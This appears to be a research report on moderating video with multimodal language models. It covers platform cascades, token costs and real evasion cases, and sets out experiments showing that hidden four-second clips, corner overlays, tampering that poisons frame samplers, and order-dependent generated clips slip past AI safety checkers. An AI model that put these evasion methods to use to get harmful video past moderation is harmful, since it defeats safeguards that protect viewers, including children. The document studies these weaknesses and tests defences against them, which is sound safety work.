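A model with a context window of one million tokens can take in about three hours of video at the default settings, or one hour at high resolution. If it read every frame, the window would fill up in less than eight minutes at low resolution and less than two minutes at high resolution. An operator would have to cut an hour of video into at least eight pieces at low resolution or 31 at high resolution. The model would judge each piece separately and might not connect a threat in one piece with an attack in the next.

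A larger window wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the older Gemini model that Qu and colleagues tested did worse when given a whole long video than when given only the relevant minutes.

On a fixed token budget, operators also have to choose between more frames and more detail. With sound included, a second of video takes 305 tokens whether it is sampled as one high-resolution frame or four low-resolution frames. Google recommends high resolution for dense text and small details, and considers low resolution sufficient for recognising most actions. Four low-resolution frames are therefore better for catching a brief punch, while one high-resolution frame is better for reading an instruction on a distant sign. A moderator looking for both has to pay for more tokens or accept being worse at detecting one of them.

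More tokens also take longer to process. A platform can hold back each upload until the check is finished, which annoys the people who post, or publish immediately and risk some viewers seeing harmful content before the check finds it. The half-price batch service makes sense only if the platform can wait, so it is no use for live streams, which viewers watch as they arrive.

### Letting the model choose what to watch

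On September 1, 2026, Google introduced a mode in which Gemini reads only parts of a video. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, call this "agentic" processing, as opposed to "static" processing, which takes frames at a fixed rate. Starting from the user's question, the model uses an internal tool to load part of the video, selecting the segment, the frame rate, and whether to load pictures, sound or the transcript. It examines the result, then either loads something else or answers. If a student asks when a lecturer first draws a certain diagram, the model can search the transcript for the topic and then look at a few minutes of the footage.

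Google advertises up to 88 percent fewer tokens, up to 66 percent lower costs and up to 7 percent better accuracy. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, lists the results of the three tests behind the claims about tokens and accuracy:

| Test | Tokens per question, static | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (complex reasoning) | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |
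| 1H-VideoQA (long videos) | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The largest saving and the largest gain in accuracy come from different tests. On Minerva, accuracy rose by 7 percent (5.3 percentage points) and the model used 58 percent fewer tokens. On 1H-VideoQA, it used 88 percent fewer tokens and accuracy rose by one point. Google chose and ran the tests, using Gemini 3.7 Flash with high reasoning, low resolution and a static baseline of one frame per second. An operator who already samples more sparsely would save less. Google did not publish a comparison of waiting times, though its guide says that agentic mode may start answering slightly later on short clips.

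The cost falls less than the token count, probably because the model has to reason about where to look, and reasoning tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. If the agentic mode used 12 percent as many tokens as before and a little under half of them were reasoning tokens, the bill would fall by about 66 percent. PPC Land suggests the same explanation, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

The baseline also matters in an example from Google's guide to tokens, where a one-hour lecture takes about 1.08 million tokens in static mode and perhaps 108,000 in agentic mode, a saving of 90 percent. The static figure matches the high-resolution rate. At the default resolution, static mode would take about 360,000 tokens, and the saving would be 70 percent.

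Agentic mode suits search because a search can stop when it finds what the user wanted. A moderator can also stop after finding something prohibited, but to clear a video it has to check all of it, including parts that looked uninteresting. Suppose the model uses 47,700 tokens on an hour-long video, all for low-resolution frames. That is enough for 681 frames. Even if every frame came from a different second, the model would have no picture from more than 80 percent of the video's seconds.

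The model also needs a clue about where to look. A transcript may mention a fight, but a silent pornographic clip in the middle of a lecture would leave no trace in it. An uploader may also try to plant false clues, as researchers have done with prompt-guided sampling.

Google recommends static processing when every frame matters. Developers can set a frame rate only in static mode, so they can't require the agentic mode to check the video at least once a second. The log in Google's example records that the model loaded something but not which seconds it loaded, so an operator couldn't use such a log to find what the model skipped. Agentic mode could still be useful after a complete static pass, to examine suspicious moments at a higher frame rate. Doshi and Lučić mention this kind of closer look as a use for it.

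### A router and a ranker

Short-video platforms save money mainly by not running their large models on most uploads. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade at TikTok and calls running a multimodal model on every video prohibitively expensive for a platform that receives hundreds of millions a day. At Gemini's December price, processing 100 million 30-second clips a day would cost about $78 million a year in input tokens.

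The first stage, the router, compares each new upload with a bank of seed videos, known examples of high-risk content. Clustering software picks some of the seeds and human annotators pick others. An encoder turns the upload into a vector, and the router passes the upload to the second stage only if its vector is close to that of a seed. Staff can respond to a new kind of violation by adding seeds, and the router needs no labelled training data. In TikTok's online test, the router passed on only 2.5 percent of the traffic.

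That stage, the ranker, is a version of the open model LLaVA built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives the visual features of the video and a question about a violation, and answers yes or no with a single token. The system takes the scores y and n that the model gives to the two possible answers and converts them into a probability of a violation:

p = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

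The operator sets the threshold at which the platform acts.

Wang and colleagues tested the ranker on 50,000 videos that the router had passed. Its best F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged videos that are violations), was 61.3 percent, compared with 36.8 percent for a conventional classifier. The original LLaVA scored only 31.3 percent, worse than the conventional classifier, so the improvement came from training on 300,000 examples, a third of them TikTok's own moderation cases, and not simply from using a larger model.

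In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted automatically on an average of 41 percent more videos, with increases ranging from 22 to 66 percent depending on the violation. Precision also improved by 19 percent, so the system must have caught more violations than before. It used 1.5 percent of the computation needed to run the ranker on all traffic.

The number of harmful videos the router still missed is unknown. Wang and colleagues say that it keeps high recall but give no figure, and they acknowledge that its limitations can lead to missed detections. Their test couldn't measure these misses because it included only videos that had already passed the router. If the router represents a whole video with one vector, two seconds of violence in a cookery video might hardly change that vector, and the ranker would never receive the video.

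### Sending on the uncertain cases

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *COEF-VQ*, describe a ByteDance system that selects videos by uncertainty instead of similarity. When someone posts a video, a small model estimates the probability that it is inappropriate. The system then calculates the entropy of the estimate,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible label. With two labels and logarithms to base 2, which fit the thresholds in the paper, entropy is 0 when the small model is certain and 1 when it considers both labels equally likely. At a threshold of 0.6, the large model gets only the videos to which the small model gives a probability between about 15 and 85 percent. The small model's verdict stands for the rest.

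The large model is LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has 7 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues tested the combination on 100,000 videos. The table gives recall at decision thresholds where 50, 70 or 80 percent of flags were correct.

| System | Videos sent to the large model | Recall at 50% precision | Recall at 70% precision | Recall at 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 75.6% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
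| Cascade, entropy threshold 0.9 | 0.79% | 79.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| Cascade, entropy threshold 0.6 | 2.22% | 81.7% | 65.2% | 43.9% |
| Cascade, entropy threshold 0.3 | 5.19% | 81.5% | 62.6% | 52.0% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 81.1% | 62.2% | 53.1% |

At 70 percent precision, the cascade that passed 2.22 percent of videos to the large model did slightly better than running the large model on every video. Apparently the small model's confident classifications were at least as good as the large model's. But at 80 percent precision, the same cascade was barely better than the small model alone. An operator who wants few false alarms would have to pass on more than twice as many videos to get most of the benefit. Even the best result at 70 percent precision leaves an omission rate of about 35 percent.

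Selecting videos by uncertainty misses confident mistakes. If the small model gives a harmful video a 2 percent probability of being harmful because the frames it received were harmless, the entropy is low and the video never reaches the large model. The large model also receives very little of each video. For this task, the team trained it on at most eight frames per video and switched off its audio encoder. If it also uses eight evenly spaced frames in service, the frames from a one-minute video are 7.5 seconds apart, and a two-second segment has a 27 percent chance of containing one of them.

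Dong and colleagues then ran a ten-day live experiment in which the cascade handled 10 percent of traffic and the small model alone handled another 10 percent. The cascade needed at most 5 percent of the graphics processors that the large model would need for all traffic. The share of views that went to inappropriate videos fell by 9.9 percent, and the platform saw no change in its main measures of user engagement. More than a month of monitoring after the launch confirmed the reduction.

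This is better evidence than a count of removals because it measures what people watched. The team calculated the view rate daily from human-labelled samples, which could include harm that neither stage had flagged if they were drawn from all views. Dong and colleagues report that the rate fell by 9.9 percent, which leaves about nine-tenths of the inappropriate views, but they don't give the rate itself, which could be one view in a hundred or one in a million. The system also made flagged videos less visible in recommendations, so the result doesn't show how many videos it removed.

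### Matching known material

The way to screen a video with the least computation is to check whether it is a copy of one the platform has already removed. When a platform removes a video, it can store a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the pictures or the sound. The software then calculates a code for every later upload and compares it with the stored ones. Platforms use codes that stay similar when someone compresses or resizes a video, because an ordinary checksum changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. If two codes are close enough, the platform treats the upload as a copy and can block it before anyone watches it, without using a model to interpret the content again.

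A new video has no stored fingerprint to match, so a person or another system has to identify it first, and people may watch it in the meantime. Heavily edited copies may also fail to match. A platform can accept looser matches to catch more of them, but then it may also block news reports that use a few seconds of the same footage. To find a known clip inside a longer video, the platform has to fingerprint many short stretches, since a single fingerprint for the whole file would mostly reflect the rest of the video.

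In September 2020, TikTok users spread a recording of a man's suicide. Theo Bertram, the company's European policy director, told British members of parliament that uploads had surged about a week after the man livestreamed his death on Facebook. The Independent's *TikTok says coordinated attack behind suicide clip uploads* reports that Bertram said groups had planned the uploads on the dark web and users had spliced and cut the recording in different ways. According to Verdict, Bertram said TikTok's emergency machine learning had detected the videos and the company had removed them quickly, but many children had already seen them.

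The week between the livestream and the surge could have been enough for Facebook to share a fingerprint of the video, which would have stopped at least the unedited copies. TikTok later proposed something similar. MLex's *Social-media platforms must work together against explicit suicide content, TikTok says* (2020) describes its letter to other platforms, which called for a coalition against the cross-posting of such material, modelled on the existing arrangement for images of child sexual abuse. If platforms shared fingerprints, only the first to identify a video would have to treat it as new.

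### Harmful footage in innocent-looking uploads

In June 2021, a video that began with a girl dancing and then cut to a killing spread widely on TikTok before the company removed it and banned the uploader. TikTok told The Independent that it had added the video to its blocking system (*Gory beheading video inserted into notorious TikTok to shock unsuspecting users*), and said elsewhere that it was detecting and blocking attempts to upload it again. A TikTok moderator thought the harmless opening had probably got the video past the automated check, according to Newshub's *TikTok apologises after graphic decapitation video goes viral* (2021).

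This is the closest real case to the cookery video with a hidden beating. It shows that such a video can reach a large audience, but not why the automated check failed. The moderator was guessing at the reason. The sampler may have skipped the killing, the model may have given it too little weight, or the check may have flagged the video too late.

Sparse sampling is very unlikely to explain how one Islamic State video evaded detection on Facebook. BBC's *ISIS 'still evading detection on Facebook', report says* describes an upload with 30 seconds from the news channel France 24 followed by 49 minutes of the Islamic State video. The propaganda made up about 99 percent of the file, so even a few frames spread across it would almost certainly have included some. Facebook was trying not to remove news reports that contain extracts from such propaganda, and the uploader apparently took advantage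 of this. If the system mistook the whole video for journalism, denser sampling wouldn't have helped.

The method is still in use. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026), a study by ISD, a research institute that tracks extremism, includes an Islamic State video that had more than 111,000 views on Instagram and showed a still picture for three seconds before the propaganda began. The picture might deceive a person scrolling past, or a system that checks only the cover image, but a sampler that covered the whole video would easily reach the frames after it. As in the other cases, outsiders can see that the video stayed up but not how the automated check handled it.

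### What the published figures count

Platforms' own statistics can look much better than these cases suggest. DT Next's *ISIS-linked accounts on Facebook still evading detection* (2020) reports that Facebook had claimed for two years in its transparency reports that it detected and deleted 99 percent of terrorism-related posts. It also describes a network of pro-Islamic State accounts that had survived on the platform.

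Both can be true because Facebook calculates the rate by dividing the number of posts it found before any user reported them by the number of all posts it acted on. Suppose users publish 1,000 terrorist posts, the automated system finds 495, users report another five, and nobody reports the remaining 500. Facebook would have found 495 of the 500 posts it acted on, or 99 percent, but half of the terrorist posts would still be up. The automated system's omission rate would be 50.5 percent. If the system got worse and users didn't report more, the published rate could stay almost the same.

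An outside search can show that some harm remains, though not what share of the total it represents. VOX-Pol's *Forgetting the basics* (2026) describes 158 prolific pro-Islamic State accounts that a researcher found on Facebook in January 2026 and considers only a small sample. The accounts had 375,788 followers in total, an average of about 2,400 each, but some people probably followed several of them, so the number of individuals is lower. The accounts were easy to find, which suggests that some of the remaining harm is not hidden in brief segments.

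The TikTok and ByteDance papers report how much traffic the first stage removed and how much computing this saved, but not how many harmful videos were in the removed traffic. An outsider therefore can't calculate the full system's omission rate from either paper. The computing savings are easy to measure because the company has a record of every video it didn't send to the large model, but finding the harmful videos among them requires someone to go back and check.

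A platform could estimate how many harmful videos it misses by having people review a random sample of the videos that every stage had cleared. The sample would have to be large because harm is rare. If one cleared video in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to watch about a million to find the roughly 100 harmful videos needed to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. For 30-second clips, that is about 8,300 hours of viewing, a year's work for fewer than five full-time reviewers. Longer videos would take more time, and reviewers would miss some harmful ones, but a platform with hundreds of millions of uploads a day could easily afford an audit of this size.

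## Experiments with short, small or faint harmful content in video

Harmful videos are rare among real uploads, so an audit has to search through an enormous number of harmless ones to find them. Researchers can avoid that search by inserting the harmful material themselves, so that they know which videos contain it. Cao and colleagues published such an experiment in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. The five open video language models they tested missed most of the inserted clips, although a person could easily see them.

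### Three kinds of insertion

The team took 200 ordinary videos from a public collection and ten harmful clips in each of three categories (violence, crime and pornography). In the first version of the test, a clip replaced four seconds of a video at a random point. In the second, it played in the bottom-right corner of every frame and took up 4 percent of the picture. In the third, it filled every frame at 50 percent opacity, so a viewer saw both scenes at once. The team then asked each model whether the video contained the clip's category of harmful content, and counted a "no" as an omission. The table gives the average omission rates for the five models.

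| Insertion | Violence | Crime | Pornography | Lowest rate for any model and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds, full frame | 99% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Small picture in the corner | 98% | 87% | 76% | 41% |
| Half-transparent overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% | 61% |

The question named the harm to look for, which made the task easier than ordinary moderation. In a follow-up study, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) found that requests to describe or summarise a video often led to more omissions than a direct question did.

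The model sometimes answered "yes" without having noticed the clip. When Cao and colleagues asked for the time, place and content of the crime, its answers were often wrong. In one video under two minutes long, the inserted clip showed a theft, but the model placed the crime at 59 minutes and described a woman with long blonde hair in a hospital. That answer would not have helped a human reviewer find the clip.

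A model that hardly ever answers "yes" can also have an omission rate near 100 percent. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video missed between 84 and 100 percent of the clips in every test, and the study doesn't report how they did on the harmful clips alone. The evidence is better for LLaVA-Video-7B, because the team gradually enlarged the corner picture until it filled the frame. Once the picture took up a quarter of the frame, the model missed fewer than 20 percent of the clips in all three categories. It could evidently recognise this material, so its failures with the smaller picture were due to how the clip was displayed.

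### Gaps between frames

Cao and colleagues propose a main cause for each kind of insertion. For the four-second clips, it is the gap between sampled frames. In their example, a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, about eight seconds apart, so a four-second clip can fit between two of them.

A clip placed at random would coincide with a sampled frame about half the time. The omission rate was 91 to 100 percent, but it would have been around 50 percent if the models had recognised every harmful frame they received.

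The follow-up includes two small tests of uniform sampling. Across 48 videos, sampling 32 frames per video captured an average of 0.92 frames from each four-second harmful clip. The sampled frames were a little over four seconds apart, so nearly every sample contained one harmful frame. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, still missed 87.5 percent of the clips with uniform sampling, apparently because one harmful frame among 32 seldom changed its answer.

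Cao and colleagues argue that the proportion of harmful frames matters more than their number. If so, sampling the whole video more densely would do little for a model that judges all the frames together, because it would add harmless frames too. A checker that judges each of the same 32 frames separately doesn't have this problem, because correctly flagging the one harmful frame would be enough. The original study similarly suggests passing randomly chosen frames through an image model before the video model sees them, but the team didn't test this and expected the extra computation to limit its use.

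### Detail lost in compression

Sampling can't explain the omissions of the corner picture, because it was in every frame. Cao and colleagues attribute these omissions to the compression of visual tokens. In LLaVA-Video-7B's 13-by-13 grid, a picture that covers 4 percent of the frame corresponds to about seven of the 169 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tested this explanation by removing or reducing the compression. They used only videos with a corner picture or an overlay that the models had already missed, and cleaned the frames with one of two image-processing methods. The models detected 4.8 percent of the clips with the usual compression and 11.0 percent without it.

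Compression therefore accounts for some of the omissions, but the models still missed 89 percent of these clips without it. The effect varied widely by model and category. Without compression, VideoLLaMA3 detected 28 percentage points more of the pornographic clips but 4 points fewer of the violent ones. A LLaVA model with 32 billion parameters gained 17 points on crime, while LLaVA-Video-7B gained at most 4 points in any category. The test may understate the benefit of removing compression, because developers had trained these models on compressed tokens. But without compression, several of the models must process four times as many visual tokens per frame.

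Zhu and colleagues think LLaVA-Video-7B gained so little because its internal representation held no usable sign of the harm. This explanation fits poorly with the earlier comparison, in which the same model's vision encoder did markedly better on harmful videos than the full model. Both results would make sense if the encoder captured the harm well enough that extra tokens added little, but the language model failed to use what it received.

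### Evidence that the language model doesn't use

The overlays are the strongest evidence that sampling and small details don't explain all the misses. They filled every frame, so any sampler would have picked them up, and they were large enough to remain visible after averaging. The models still missed 82 to 93 percent of them. Changing the opacity between 30 and 70 percent made little difference to three of the five models and helped the other two only slightly.

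Cao and colleagues conclude that the language model gives too little weight to visual information and too much to patterns it learned from text. Their main evidence is the comparison between the encoder and the full model, which has two weaknesses. First, an encoder can't answer a question by itself, so researchers have to read its output with a separate method, and a method built for one yes-or-no decision has an easier task than a general model. Second, the results are divided by type of harm, not by type of insertion, so they don't show that the encoder recognised the overlays in particular. An encoder could well misread an overlay, because two blended scenes make an unusual picture.

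Research on still images also supports the explanation. Cao and colleagues took their method from *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. The full models often did no better than chance, although their encoders held the information needed. Fu and colleagues could still read that information at every layer of the language model, so it had not simply been lost on the way.

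Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are. They asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether its internal representation of the image supported the right answer. They estimated that it did in 84 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with cautious lower bounds of 78 and 61 percent.

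Counting errors show a similar pattern. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, where a model tends to give the usual number. It reports that in about half of such errors by a smaller Qwen model, and 62.5 percent of those by a larger one, the correct count was clearly readable in a middle layer before the usual count replaced it.

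The research is mixed. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the language model at first improves the visual information it receives. On tasks that involve outlining objects, the information builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the encoder's output in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* and found that the language model could largely make up for it. Models can therefore probably use pictures in general, but seem to lose visual evidence mainly when something else, such as a strong expectation, favours a different answer. A cookery video overlaid with faint footage of a beating might be such a case, though none of these studies tested one.

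If the evidence is already inside the model, developers may be able to recover it without a better encoder. When Veikherman and colleagues increased a model's attention to the relevant object, they corrected errors twice as often where the evidence was present as where it was absent. A moderator usually doesn't know where to direct that attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoid this problem by using the model's own attention to choose which regions to highlight. Their method needs no training and improved accuracy in four model families. It would be worth testing on harmful video.

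### Small samples and older models

Each omission rate in the original study comes from 200 videos but only ten harmful clips, so each clip appears about 20 times. If a model happens to recognise one clip wherever it appears, the rate falls by ten percentage points. The differences between violence, crime and pornography could therefore partly reflect which clips the team picked.

The five models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on two graphics cards. The follow-up tested six open models, including the newer Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. With uniform sampling, these models missed 93 to 99 percent of four-second clips. The team had altered the clips for another purpose, which may have raised the miss rates. The 87.5 percent for Qwen3-VL is a fairer comparison because it was the same for every version of the clip, but it comes from a much smaller test. Both results suggest that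 the weakness has persisted in newer open models, but the research teams overlap, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Neither study tested a proprietary model, and no published work seems to have repeated the insertion tests on current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The nearest evidence comes from *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which tested models on real TikTok videos. A Gemini model detected 52 percent of harmful videos when given selected frames and 58 percent when given the video itself. GPT-4o-mini detected 47 percent from frames, and a Qwen model detected 24 percent either way.

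Those omission rates of 42 to 76 percent are lower than the ones for inserted clips, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the TikTok videos weren't made to hide anything and two human annotators decided which were harmful. They judged about a third of the videos that Gemini flagged from frames to be harmless. We can't infer from these results how often a commercial model would miss a four-second clip, but they give little reason to assume that it would reliably catch one.

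### Sampling guided by the question

If one harmful frame among 32 is too few, a sampler that looks for harmful frames should help. The follow-up tested this with six models and three prompt-guided samplers that kept 32 frames from each video, again using four-second clips.

| Sampler | How it chooses frames | Average omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (original study) | Equal intervals | Roughly 90% |
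| DKS | Relevance to the question, avoiding similar frames | 42% |
| AKS | Relevance, with some frames spread across the video | 30% |
| FRAG | Relevance alone | 16.7% |

This order is consistent with how the methods select frames. Frames from the same short clip look alike, so DKS discards some of them as repetitive. AKS reserves part of its sample for the rest of the video. FRAG does neither, and can fill its sample with harmful frames if they score highest. In the main tests, where sampling at one frame per second made four harmful frames available, AKS and FRAG kept an average of 3.5 to 3.8 of them.

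The improvement is large, but the test favoured the samplers. The team gave each sampler a description of the harmful clip as its question, and a moderator rarely has such a specific question. The 90 percent figure for uniform sampling also comes from the earlier study, which used a partly different set of models.

Prompt-guided sampling can do worse than sampling at a fixed interval if the sample is too small. In a separate test with about 136 candidate frames per video, AKS kept none of the four harmful frames when limited to 16 frames, an average of 1.69 when limited to 32, and 2.86 when limited to 64. Sixteen evenly spaced frames would have included a harmful one almost half the time.

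These samplers also choose only from a set of candidate frames. FRAG starts with 256 evenly spaced frames and scores each one with a full video language model, which takes a lot of compute. In an hour-long video, the candidates would be 14 seconds apart, so a four-second clip would have only a 28 percent chance of appearing in any of them.

An uploader can also defeat this protection by tampering with the clip. Tampering raised the average omission rate to between 84 and 97 percent across all 18 combinations of sampler and model.

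### Which defences helped

The follow-up tested seven defences against the tampered clips, using LLaVA-Video-7B with the DKS sampler. The rates are averages over six kinds of harm, including terrorism, scams and suicide.

| Defence | What it does | Omission rate | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.2% | |
| AdvIT | Checks whether neighbouring frames are consistent | 91.2% | 2.0 |
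| PAD | Finds and removes suspicious patches | 91.0% | 2.2 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds each frame | 87.3% | 5.9 |
| CD | Filters out unusual data | 85.5% | 7.7 |
| VLM-Det | Adds a second harm detector | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| De-Pois | Detects manipulated data | 84.5% | 8.7 |
| ERS | Combines relevance scores from several models | 77.5% | 15.7 |

ERS helped most because tampering that misleads one scoring model may not mislead another. Even with ERS, the moderator missed more than three-quarters of the clips. CD and De-Pois did slightly better than the image-cleaning methods, although both were designed to protect training data. VLM-Det probably helped so little because it examined only the frames the sampler had chosen.

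These figures are also the best case for the defences, since the team didn't design the clips to evade them. Cao and colleagues expect that an uploader who knew about ERS or VLM-Det could weaken the protection further, but they didn't build or test such an attack.

Asking the model again didn't help either. The team asked each of the three models that can hold a conversation about harm, requested a description, and then told it to check again with some guidance. The omission rate was generally about the same as after a single question, or higher. Sometimes a model then labeled the video harmful but named the wrong event, for example a theft instead of a shooting.

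Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test of eleven defences that clean the frames after sampling. It included tampered clips as well as the three kinds of plain insertion, and the models had missed every video before the defences were applied. On average, the defences recovered 4.9 percent of the clips that relied on avoiding the sampler and 3.0 percent of the corner pictures and overlays. The corner pictures and overlays were harder to recover, even though they appeared in every frame, because cleaning removes unusual patterns and these insertions contained ordinary footage.

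The choice of model explained about eight times as much of the variation in these results as the choice of defence. The 32-billion-parameter LLaVA model and VideoLLaMA3 accounted for 78 percent of all detections. So an operator would probably gain more from comparing models on its own kind of footage than from adding an image-cleaning filter to a weak model.

Pornography was easier to recover than violence or crime, perhaps because one frame is often enough to identify it. The only defence designed for video recovered 3.4 percent of clips, compared with an average of 4.2 percent for the ten image methods. It relies on smooth motion between frames, but the sampled frames could be several seconds apart. These gaps also make it hard to detect harm that depends on the order of events.

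### Re-encoding the upload

Platforms usually re-encode an upload and make copies at several sizes. The follow-up measured how this affects tampered clips with the AKS sampler:

| Copy that the moderator screens | Harmful frames kept, out of 4 | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original upload | 0.72 | 94% |
| Re-encoded with H.264 | 1.22 | 83% |
| Re-encoded with H.265 | 1.28 | 82% |
| Re-encoded with H.264, stronger compression | 1.52 | 77% |
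| Reduced to 360p | 1.85 | 46% |

Reducing the video to 360p lowered the omission rate by 48 points, three times as much as the best of the seven defences, though that comparison involves different samplers. It may also need almost no extra processing if the platform already makes a 360p copy. The operator only has to make sure the moderator screens that copy instead of the original.

At 360p, the sampler kept about as many harmful frames as it did from untampered clips, where it kept 1.69 on average. The omission rate was still higher than the 30 percent for plain insertions with this sampler. The difference may mean little, because the two tests used different videos. Alternatively, some effect of the tampering may have remained, or the smaller picture may have made the harm harder to recognise.

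A 360p frame has a ninth as many pixels as a full HD frame, which could make a small corner picture or a line of writing unreadable. An operator could screen the 360p copy for brief harmful clips and a few full-size frames for fine detail. Even after re-encoding, the moderator still missed almost half of the clips, and the team didn't test clips that an uploader had prepared to withstand re-encoding.

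### Four recommendations for operators

Cao and colleagues recommend four measures that don't require changing the models. They didn't test the four together, and they warn that none is sufficient alone.

They suggest varying the number of frames the sampler keeps, so that an uploader can't know how much tampering is needed. Their measurements indicate that the range should include some large samples. When tampered clips had about 136 candidate frames, AKS kept 0.58 harmful frames in a sample of 32, 1.31 in a sample of 64 and 3.25 in a sample of 128. Varying the number between 16 and 32 would therefore achieve little. But a sample of 128 includes nearly every candidate, so the operator loses most of the savings from sampling.

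An operator should also run a harm filter built on a different model from the one that scores relevance. The weak result for VLM-Det suggests that this filter needs its own frames too. Evenly spaced frames would be a sensible choice, because the uniform sampler kept the same frames with or without tampering, including an average of 0.92 harmful frames per clip. The filter would then have one harmful frame to judge in most videos, though the study didn't measure how often a per-frame checker would recognise it.

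An operator can catch harmful frames that the sampler rejected by auditing a random selection of the discarded frames. Suppose a sampler keeps 32 of 130 candidates and discards all four harmful frames. If the operator checks ten of the 98 discarded frames at random and recognises any harm in them, it has a 35 percent chance of catching the clip. A 95 percent chance requires checking about 50 frames, which is more than the sampler kept. Small audits are more useful against repeat offenders. If someone uploads five such videos, checking ten discarded frames from each gives an 89 percent chance of catching at least one. The operator can then examine the rest of the account's uploads in full.

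The last measure is to log the relevance scores so that staff can look for sudden drops afterwards. A few numbers per frame take little storage, and staff could use the log to see which parts of a video the sampler had rejected. But an advertisement or a change of scene can also cause a sudden drop, and the study gives no false alarm rate for such a check. Logs also help only after the decision, when people may already have watched the video. They may be most useful for helping an operator decide where to direct its audits.

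## Harm that appears only in the order of the frames

The clips in those insertion experiments contained frames that looked harmful on their own, but some harmful videos have no such frame. Suppose a four-second clip shows a toddler's hand moving towards a hot stove and ends before the hand touches it. Played backwards, the same frames show the toddler pulling the hand away. Someone who saw only one frame couldn't tell which version it came from.

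### The proof

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* proves that a checker that ignores order can't separate two such versions. A per-frame checker gives each frame f a harm score s(f) between 0 and 1. It then takes the highest score in the video,

b(V) = max s(f)

and blocks the video if b(V) is above a threshold. If a video has three frames with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, b(V) is 0.3. Shuffling the frames rearranges the three scores, but the highest is still 0.3. The video and its shuffle therefore get the same verdict at every threshold. If the shuffle is harmless and the checker passes it, the checker must pass the harmful original too.

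An operator could lower the threshold until the checker blocks both, but the checker would then also block harmless videos with similar frames, such as the one in which the toddler pulls away. The proof also applies to a better image model, because it still scores each frame separately.

The same argument covers some models that process a whole video. These turn each frame into a vector ψ(f), combine the vectors with an operation ⊕ that ignores order, such as averaging, and calculate a score from the result:

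g(V) = Φ(ψ(f₁) ⊕ ψ(f₂) ⊕ … ⊕ ψ(f_T))

An average is the same in any order, so the score is too, however sophisticated the final step Φ may be.

The proof assumes that the checker scores every frame. A checker that inspects only certain positions can reach different verdicts on a video and a shuffled copy, because shuffling may move a harmful frame into an inspected position. But if every frame would pass, the verdict is the same whichever frames the checker inspects.

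### Models outside the proof

The proof also doesn't cover most video language models, because they receive information about the order of the frames. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, studied three families of open models. All three attach position numbers to the tokens of each frame, and two of them, Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, also put a written timestamp before each frame.

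Rahman reversed the frames but left the position numbers in their original order. Qwen3-VL tended to describe the reversed video, while Molmo2 described the original. When the position numbers matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 described the reversed video correctly. An uploader can't change these numbers, but an operator whose software assigns them wrongly could get wrong answers from Molmo2.

A model can also receive the order of the frames and make almost no use of it. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* tested X-CLIP, a model that scores how well a video matches a written description, on 168 real clips of people in action. Its average score was 0.2429 with the frames in order and 0.2430 with them shuffled. The proof doesn't strictly apply to X-CLIP, but in practice the model was blind to frame order on these clips.

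### Generated clips that passed the checker

The team, which included two researchers from the insertion experiments, wanted to know how often such harm gets past screening on services that generate videos from written prompts. Companies don't publish how they screen these videos, so the team built a typical system from open-source parts rather than testing a live service. A generator called LTX-Video made clips of 97 frames, about four seconds long, and an image classifier called Q16 checked eight evenly spaced frames from each. The team set Q16's threshold to flag about 5 percent of harmless clips.

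The prompts came from a publicly available safety benchmark. Fifty-two described "sequential actions", which become harmful through a series of innocent-looking steps. Another 71 required the viewer to connect otherwise innocent elements. The team made four clips from each prompt, using a different random seed (the number that determines the generator's random choices) for each clip. An attempt succeeded if the clip passed Q16 but an automated judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rated it harmful when given the same eight frames in order.

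With unmodified prompts, 17 of the 52 sequential actions (32.7 percent) succeeded in at least one of their four clips. The rate per clip was 12.5 percent. None of the other 71 prompts succeeded. The team also tried three ways of rewriting the prompts. The best raised the rate for sequential actions to 44.2 percent, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be due to chance.

They then checked all 97 frames of each successful clip. For 13 of the 52 sequential actions, or 25 percent, at least one clip from the unmodified prompt still passed. Across all the prompts and ways of writing them, 107 clips had passed the eight-frame check:

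| Result of checking all 97 frames | Clips | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| At least one frame flagged | 35 (33%) | Inspect more frames |
| No frame flagged | 72 (67%) | Use the order of the frames |

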